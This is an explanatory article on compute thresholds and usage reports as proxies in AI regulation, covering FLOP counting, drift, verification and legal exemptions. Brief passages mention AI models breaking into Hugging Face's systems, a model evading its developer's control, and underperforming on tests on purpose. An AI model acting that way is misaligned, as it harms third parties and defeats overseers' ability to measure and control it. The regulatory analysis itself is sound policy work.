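# Compute thresholds and usage reports as regulatory proxies when AI activity moves outside them

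## What compute thresholds and usage reports are meant to track

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or presumes that the model needs scrutiny. A usage report is a company's count or classification of how people use its model, compiled from its own records. Regulators and researchers rely on both because nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is, and only the companies can see what hundreds of millions of people type into chatbots.

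The target of a rule or statistic is what it is meant to track, such as a model's dangerous capabilities or the amount of AI use in a country. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the target because it is easier to observe. It works as long as enough of the relevant activity happens where it is recorded and the same measurement continues to indicate the same thing about the target.

### Training, fine-tuning, inference and access

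A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second.

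Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, such as medical questions with good answers. It usually takes far less computation than the original training run. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce output, such as a reply to a user's request. A single reply takes very little computation compared with a training run, but across a service with hundreds of millions of users, total inference computation can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude, according to the same article.

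A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can count every request sent to the model through its website, app or application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and fine-tune the model. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with their copies.

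### Two proxies with different targets

Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability and, through capability, for the harm the model could do. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors and manage more tasks, although compute is only a rough guide to what any single model can do.

California's law on large AI models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), uses computation only to determine which developers must comply, and defines the catastrophic risks it targets by their consequences. Under the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious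 crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The reasons for choosing computation are largely practical. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, and others can verify the amount afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider similar qualities when it reviews the law's definitions each year: how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can check it.

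Usage reports are meant to track how much people use AI, what they use it for, and how far that use influences work, opinion or markets. Providers can count accounts or requests and sort conversations by subject. Some legal rules also use such counts; the European Union's criteria for its strictest class of models, for example, include the number of registered users. Neither proxy can replace the other, because a free chatbot built on a modest model may have an enormous audience, while a company's own engineers may be the only users of its most capable model for months before release. SB 53 addresses the second case by separately requiring large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

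Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by application. Software that screens job applicants would face strict duties, but a spam filter would not. General-purpose models fitted badly into this scheme because one model can underlie thousands of applications. The final Act added duties for the providers of the models themselves. Uuk is an interested party, since his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had asked for such a change in 2021.

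### Compute thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act (2024), *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that a 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed other parts of the Act, but Article 51 still has its original wording.

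California, New York and Illinois use a figure ten times higher and define "frontier model" by it in almost identical words. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul found New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act not specific enough, and in 2026 signed amendments to bring it into line with California's law, SB 53. The amended New York text (State Senate bill S. 8828), SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all count the original training run together with any fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. All three laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

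The start dates differ more than the definitions. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 news report, states that the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. The statute sets that date for a disclosure statement that large developers must file, and gives them until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and retain an auditor.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

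| Law | Training compute | What crossing the amount triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate and attack-test the model, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Duties in application since 2 August 2025 and enforceable since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, per Uuk |
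| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency reports and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a public safety framework and risk summaries | In force since January 2026, per The Paypers |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; above $500 million, also registration with the state | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration portal open, per The Paypers |
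| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | As in New York; above $500 million, also a yearly independent audit | Signed in July 2026; disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028, per Illinois General Assembly |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

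South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses 10^26 FLOP, but in combination with other criteria. These include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, says a model must meet every criterion. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill of July 2026, would apply the 10^26 figure nationwide. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors was rewriting it so that it would leave more protective state laws in force.

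The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At that pace, developers go from one threshold to the other in 17 to 20 months.

### Leakage and drift

Each proxy has a measured channel, which is where it is recorded. For training compute, the channel is the training run a developer declares, and for usage, it is the provider's own servers. Coverage is the share of the target activity that passes through the measured channel.

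Leakage occurs when activity leaves the channel and coverage falls. For example, if a hospital stops sending requests to a provider's API and runs an open-weight model on its own computers instead, the provider's count drops even though the hospital's doctors use AI as much as before. Training compute can leak in a similar way when a team obtains a strong model by adapting someone else's, because no one has a large new training run to declare.

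Drift occurs when activity stays in the channel but the same reading comes to mean something different. Suppose a provider records a million requests a day, nearly all of them questions from people. Two years later it still records a million a day, but most come from software agents, programs that call the model hundreds of times to finish one job. Coverage has not changed, but the same count now reflects a different kind of use and probably far fewer separate tasks.

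A fixed compute threshold corresponds to more capable models over time because training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms for language models contribute the equivalent of a doubled training budget every nine months. At a constant rate, the 30 months from the AI Act's adoption in June 2024 to December 2026 allow about 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten. A run of 10^25 FLOP would now produce roughly what 10^26 FLOP produced when legislators chose the threshold. The rate may not have held over those months, but even half the rate would give a factor of about three.

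How a legislature should correct for drift depends on what it wants the threshold to catch. If the concern is a fixed level of danger, the threshold ought to fall, since less computation now suffices to reach that level. It ought to rise if the aim is to catch whichever developers lead the field, since they keep training larger models and a run of 10^25 FLOP stops being exceptional. SB 53's yearly reviews, due from January 2027, point towards raising it, because they are meant to keep the definition on models "at the frontier". The statute also states that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require new legislation. Article 51 of the AI Act does not specify a direction. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

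Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities rely on it for control. In the familiar examples, people game the rule, as when English householders bricked up windows to lower their window tax. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations. But leakage and drift can happen without any intent to evade the rule. The hospital may have moved to its own computers to keep patient records in the building. Researchers who make training more efficient want to save money or publish a result, and would do the same if no country had a threshold. Penalties for evasion would therefore leave much of the problem in place, and a regulator would still have to re-estimate coverage or revise the threshold.

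### How falling coverage hides growth

Recorded use equals total use multiplied by coverage, the share of use that providers' reports include. In a hypothetical country, total AI use is 100 units in one year and coverage is 80%, so recorded use is 80. The next year, total use rises to 150, but coverage falls to 50% because much of the new activity runs on open-weight models, so recorded use falls to 75.

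Total use grew by half, from 100 units to 150, but reported use fell by about 6%, from 80 units to 75. Use outside the reports rose from 20 units to 75. Anyone who had only the reports would conclude that use had fallen. An analyst who knew about the gap but assumed that coverage was still 80% would divide 75 by 0.8, get about 94, and still infer a decline. Reported use would have stayed at 80 if coverage had fallen only to about 53%.

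The provider's records cannot show what share of AI use they cover, because that share depends on activity the provider never sees. The mix of recorded uses may also shift. If programmers are quicker than other users to run models on their own machines, the reports will understate programming's share of use, and classifying the remaining conversations carefully will not correct this. Conversely, when companies switch from their own installations to a provider's API, recorded use rises even if total use does not.

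### First screen or final measure

How much this matters depends on how the number is used. A proxy can serve as a first screen, which selects cases for closer examination and leaves the conclusion to other evidence, or as a final measure, where the reading itself is the conclusion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using training compute as a first screen, calling a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

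A screen can tolerate a fair number of false alarms. If a harmless model crosses 10^25 FLOP, its developer pays for an evaluation that finds little. Missing a harmful model is more serious because it may never be examined more closely. A final measure has to keep both kinds of error small. If people compare it across years, its coverage and meaning must also stay stable or change by a known amount.

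The laws in force mix the two roles. Above 10^26 operations, the state laws use compute as a screen. They don't declare the model dangerous, but they require large developers to assess whether it is. Below that threshold, compute alone excludes a model, so one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under these statutes, whatever capabilities it shows in tests. The AI Act is less likely to miss such a model because the Commission can designate it on other evidence, but someone has to notice the model first.

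Usage reports can help identify changes worth investigating even when their coverage is poor. A sudden rise in medical questions on one provider's servers may be reason enough for a health ministry to commission a survey, and it hardly matters for that decision whether the provider handles half or four fifths of all such questions. An estimate of national AI use depends more on coverage. In the illustration above, a statistics office that published the recorded figures as the national trend would have reported a fall in a year when use grew by 50%.

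## How training compute is counted and why it predicts capability

Using a compute threshold as a first screen requires an estimate of how much computation went into each model. Developers can estimate this from the size of the model and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, recommends reporting both estimates. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

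### Counting from the model and its data

The parameter-based estimate is a single multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process each piece of text. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run, counting text again each time the developer reuses it.

The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or four per active parameter.

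In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N is smaller than the model's full size. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

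That is about a third of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. That total is almost four times the EU threshold but below the American one. Newer models have replaced both, but the two remain useful examples because their developers published unusually detailed accounts of the training.

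The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, and this computation grows with the passage's length. About 5% of Llama's training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. A detailed calculation that includes this computation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, 6 or 7% more than the simple formula.

The formula also works in reverse. If Mistral Large 4, a model of October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, it would reach the EU threshold at:

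10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13 tokens

The model would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion training tokens. Training on 25 trillion tokens would take about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on 40 trillion would take about 1.2 × 10^25. An outsider who knew the model's size but not the amount of training data could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Counting from the hardware

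The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can perform per second. It depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip reaches about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers, so using the wrong figure makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of about two. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. It is usually between 20 and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

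Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100, an older chip, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak rate of 3.12 × 10^14 per second. At 40% utilisation, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^19.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips. If utilisation was 40%, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and needed about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 20% utilisation, the same total would have taken 134 days. An estimate of training compute based on the number of chips and the dates of a run can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two if utilisation has to be guessed.

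Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. That difference is small next to the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, but it matters for a model close to either one. For such cases, the study's main text proposes the geometric mean of the two estimates, while its annex proposes the harmonic mean. If the estimates are 7.2 × 10^24 and 14.4 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, while the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, which is below it.

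A developer can calculate the parameter-based estimate before training and break it down by technique, but has to disclose the model's design and dataset size, which many companies keep secret. Hardware records reveal less about the model and capture all the work the chips did, but they cannot separate two jobs running on the same chip, and they miss computation on other companies' machines. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation. They would let developers submit averages instead of logs for every chip, since some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

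### What belongs in the total

Both methods give the number of operations in a piece of work, but someone still has to decide which work to include. According to Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the AI Act, cumulative compute covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the first, large training run on a broad body of text), synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material) and fine-tuning.

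In its July guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) told providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Annex 1 of the JRC study uses a narrower test, under which a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

| Activity | European Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues, Annex 1 |
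|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training before release | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Exploratory work and failed runs | Does not count if it helps only through what people learn from it | Does not count |
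| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Does not count |
| Merging several trained models | Training of the merged weights counts | A shared base counts once, plus the extra training of each model |

The two differ most on private synthetic data. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten, and counts the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose the model generating the samples and the model being trained each have N active parameters. Generation needs only forward passes, so it takes 2N operations per token. Because the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token in the final dataset takes 20N operations to produce and 6N to train on.

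The total for this part of the training is therefore 26N per token under the Commission's method and 6N under Annex 1. If the developer published the dataset, the Commission's total would also drop to 6N, although the model would be the same. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Erben and colleagues left out the generation of reusable data partly because auditors cannot readily tell which model wrote it or how many samples its maker threw away. They acknowledge that Recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation.

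Both definitions include the compute used to generate data that is useful only to the model being trained. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would have left out 99.8% of these operations. Annex 1 includes the search because the resulting positions suited the program's skill level at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model produces attempts at a task and learns from their scores.

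Developers also run many experiments before the final training run. Both definitions exclude the compute used for experiments that only help engineers choose a better design. But if a developer starts the final model from the weights of an earlier run, the Commission's guidelines require it to count the compute used to produce those weights.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that counting it would force developers to recalculate the total for every new version. The argument that fine-tuning adds little has weakened since they wrote in 2024. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. According to an estimate in the JRC study, DeepSeek-R1,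 a 2025 model trained to reason at length, used about 20% of its compute budget after pre-training. With that split, a model pre-trained with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would use 1.06 × 10^25 in total. It would cross the EU threshold under Recital 111 but not under Heim and Koessler's definition.

The definitions are hard to apply when a model builds on someone else's, for example in deciding how much of a teacher model's compute to count in distillation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets a separate test for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

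### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler consider correlation with capability the most important property of training compute. The evidence begins with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as developers increase model size, data and compute together, a pattern they call a scaling law.

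The research organisation Epoch AI compared the loss of 231 language models with their training compute and publication date, and found that larger runs clearly tended to have lower loss. This supports using compute to compare models of very different sizes, but it is weaker evidence for a precise cut-off because the models also differed in their data and methods. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for leading models rose by about eight orders of magnitude over a decade, while language models went from limited tools to broadly capable ones. Many other things also improved during that decade, so the trend doesn't show how much of the gain came from compute.

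The argument that compute predicts risk has three steps. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because none of these correlations is perfect. If, for example, each quantity depended linearly on the one before it, with a correlation of 0.8 at every step, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The last step also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks or power companies can withstand an attack.

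Training compute can also be estimated early. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider learns this when it has fixed the design and committed the chips, between a few days and two weeks before pre-training starts. By then, it has usually run smaller experiments and can predict the total compute with confidence. The regulator gets some notice but has no finished model to test yet. If a provider trains one model continuously instead of in separate runs, there may be no single moment when it commits.

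Training compute is fairly hard to game because, with the same training method, a smaller run generally produces a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, since a developer can make a model underperform on a test without making it less capable. However, compute is hard to game only for work that the rules count. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition gives developers a reason to move work into forms of training that it leaves out.

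The cost of training keeps smaller organisations out of scope. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates used a rental price they called optimistic and excluded the cost of staff and earlier experiments. The computation that machine learning chips deliver per dollar has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that pace held, a 10^25 run would cost roughly half as much in late 2026, and more companies could afford it.

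Outsiders can also check compute without seeing a model's design, because the companies that rent out chips know how many each customer used. Most of these arguments come from the same circle of researchers, and Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Where the correlation is weak

Compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one of them. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although performance on some of these tasks recovered in still larger models. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler explain that this can depend on the scoring, because a model gets no credit for coming closer to the answer to a mathematics problem if only the exact answer counts.

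Post-training can improve a particular skill with very little compute. On GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% accuracy. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the model's original training compute. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63% by similar methods. These small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning that larger ones show across subjects.

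The effect on overall performance can be much smaller. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 405B, a modified version of Llama 3.1 405B, on pairs of better and worse answers. This step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. But research that Heim and Koessler cite suggests that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute five- to twentyfold.

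Including post-training in the total does not solve this problem. If a technique adds 1% to the count but improves a skill as much as five times the compute would, the total is accurate but a poor guide to that skill. Many harms legislators worry about depend on particular skills, such as finding weaknesses in software, so a good correlation between compute and average performance offers limited reassurance.

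Critics and regulators both acknowledge that training compute has limits as a proxy for capability. Erben and colleagues respond to researcher Sara Hooker's 2024 argument that small models increasingly outperform larger ones and that the relationship between compute and performance had become unpredictable. They concede that better methods let smaller models catch up, and rely on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models improve. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. More efficient training and extra computation at inference further weaken the link between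 training compute and capability.

### Checking declared totals

A regulator can check a developer's figure by comparing the two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the comparison cannot reliably distinguish a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one of 1.5 × 10^25, even though only the second crosses the EU threshold. Electricity use during training could provide a third estimate, but all three may rest on information from the developer, who could supply false figures that agree with each other.

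Cloud companies can provide more independent evidence. They already record how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Multiplying these two numbers by the chips' speed gives an upper limit on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. The check is less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

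The rules on what to count can make training compute harder to verify. A cloud company's records might show that a customer performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations, but not how many of them went into safety tests or public synthetic data, which the Commission excludes from the count. To verify those exclusions, the regulator needs the developer's own records. A simpler definition would be easier to check, even if it tracked capability less closely.

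Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request information from model providers and evaluate their models. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must document the compute, training time and energy they used. These powers give regulators access to the developer's account of a training run, but Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that the Act left it unclear whether regulators could also obtain data from cloud companies. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so regulators would need other governments' cooperation even if the Act clearly gave them this power. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof.

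### Finding undeclared runs

If a developer does not declare a training run, the regulator has no figure to check and must first find out who has enough chips. One proposal is to require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do under money-laundering law. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 included a limited version for foreign customers. Erben and colleagues were unsure whether the AI Act would allow such a requirement.

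Governments could also keep a register of large computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity data. The US order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 10^25, the European threshold, in less than three. A register meant to support the European threshold would therefore have to include much smaller clusters.

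The regulator can also ask for an explanation if a released model does far better on tests than its declared compute would suggest. The cause may be an undeclared training run, but it may also be better data or distillation from a stronger model, so the result can only justify an investigation. Employees may know about a run that does not appear in any outside record, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. Chips that log their own work could offer stronger proof, but the technology was not ready in 2025.

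Regulators who look for large clusters also assume that advanced training happens in a few large places. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that limits on training compute will work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters. Some companies already spread training over several data centres, and the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one site encourages more of them to do so. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, conclude that this makes training harder to detect but does not reduce the compute it needs. Regulators can therefore still learn as much about a model from its total training compute, but they can rely less on a map of large clusters to find out who is training one.

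## Exemptions that take models and developers out of the count

A model can fall outside a law even when its compute is counted correctly. Legislators have written exemptions based on the developer's revenue or status, how the developer releases the model, the model's purpose, or the date it reached the market.

An exemption can remove a duty, the information that the duty would have produced, or both. Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the provider may then argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. A provider that wins this argument avoids the strictest duties, but the Commission still knows that the model exists. If a developer never has to notify anyone, the regulator may not know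 that the model exists. Such unknown models distort estimates of coverage the most, because nobody knows how many there are.

### Revenue floors

The heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to a "large frontier developer". SB 53 limits this term to developers that, together with their affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous year. A developer with less revenue does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must still report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a basic transparency report when it releases a frontier model.

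The text in AGORA's archive requires seven items in that basic report: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The report does not have to state training compute, so readers can infer from its publication that the model exceeded 10^26 operations, but not by how much.

The report is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company below the revenue floor that keeps its model in-house therefore does not have to publish one. New York and Illinois require disclosure statements only from large frontier developers, so the company would not have to provide one there either. All three states may remain unaware of the model unless a critical safety incident occurs.

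Revenue is also a proxy. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on "well-resourced" developers, but a company can have ample resources and no sales. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, and perhaps half that at late-2026 prices. A start-up with $1 billion from investors could pay for several such runs and stay below the revenue floor.

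Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, it also takes time to cover a fast-growing developer. If a developer earned $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028. Illinois would then give it 90 days before it had to retain an auditor. Splitting the business into subsidiaries would not reduce the revenue counted, since the laws add up the revenue of companies under common control. But an investor's revenue does not count if the investor has no control over the developer.

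Whether a developer faces penalties can also depend on its size. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

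### Universities, government and defence

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are "engaging in academic research" on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. These bodies have no duties under the Act for exempt work, so the state doesn't even receive their incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no such exemption. The loss of information is probably small for now, since few universities can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run, but it could grow as computation gets cheaper.

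The New York and Illinois laws apply to a "person", and both definitions of that term end with "any other nongovernmental organization or group", so a government laboratory that trained its own frontier model would probably not be covered. All three states also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, which narrows what a company must assess even when the law covers its model.

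Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells the same model to civilian customers, the Act still covers that sale, and the Commission can learn about the model. The Commission may have no record of a system built only for an army.

### The EU's relief for open-source models

The AI Act has no revenue floor for general-purpose models, but it exempts providers that release them under a free and open-source licence from some obligations. Uuk explains that these providers need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. They do not have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) stresses that models classified as having systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption.

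The exemption therefore depends on a compute total that it also makes harder to check. Outsiders can read an open model's size from its published files, but they also need the number of training tokens to tell whether it has crossed the threshold. That number may not be public, and exempt providers do not have to prepare the technical documentation that would record the compute.

If the provider underestimates its total training compute and does not notify the Commission, it will continue to act as if it were exempt. It will not carry out the evaluations, incident reporting or security measures required for systemic-risk models, or keep the ordinary technical documentation. A closed model's provider could make the same mistake, but it would still have to document its training, and the Commission could ask for those documents.

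### Research

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption takes them out of the Act altogether, so its duties don't apply and regulators don't receive the information it would otherwise require. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development, but only until the model is placed on the market or put into service.

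The Act does not define scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats experiments under controlled conditions as scientific research if they use less than a tonne of a substance per year, and puts work to develop a product or improve its production in a separate category. By analogy, training a deliberately deceptive model to study deception would be scientific research, but building a model to speed up work on the company's next commercial model would not.

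The word "sole" and Recital 25, which treats product-oriented research separately, support this narrow reading. The comparison with chemicals is less persuasive, because a limit in tonnes has no obvious counterpart in FLOP. Pistillo also notes that EU data protection law takes a broader view, under which scientific research can include technological development and privately funded work. If the Commission or a court adopted that view for AI, companies could claim the exemption for much more of their internal research.

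### Models that stay inside a company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), a response to the incident, argues that companies cannot assume the AI Act leaves out models they keep in-house.

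The opposing case begins with Article 2, which applies the Act to AI systems when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. The latter can include the provider's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 adds that the model duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

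Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the duties for general-purpose models would apply despite this wording, even if no customer ever had access. Companies rarely use a model on its own internally. They build it into a system, such as a coding agent with access to files and computers, and put that system into service when employees start using it. Recital 97 treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider has integrated it into its own system and put that system into service.

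He adds that excluding these models would be odd, because the Act could then cover an internal system built on a narrow, less capable model but not one built on the company's most capable general model.

The Commission's guidelines support part of this argument. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that their examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that bank staff use to answer customers would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether a model qualifies when it only helps engineers design a later model that the company may never sell.

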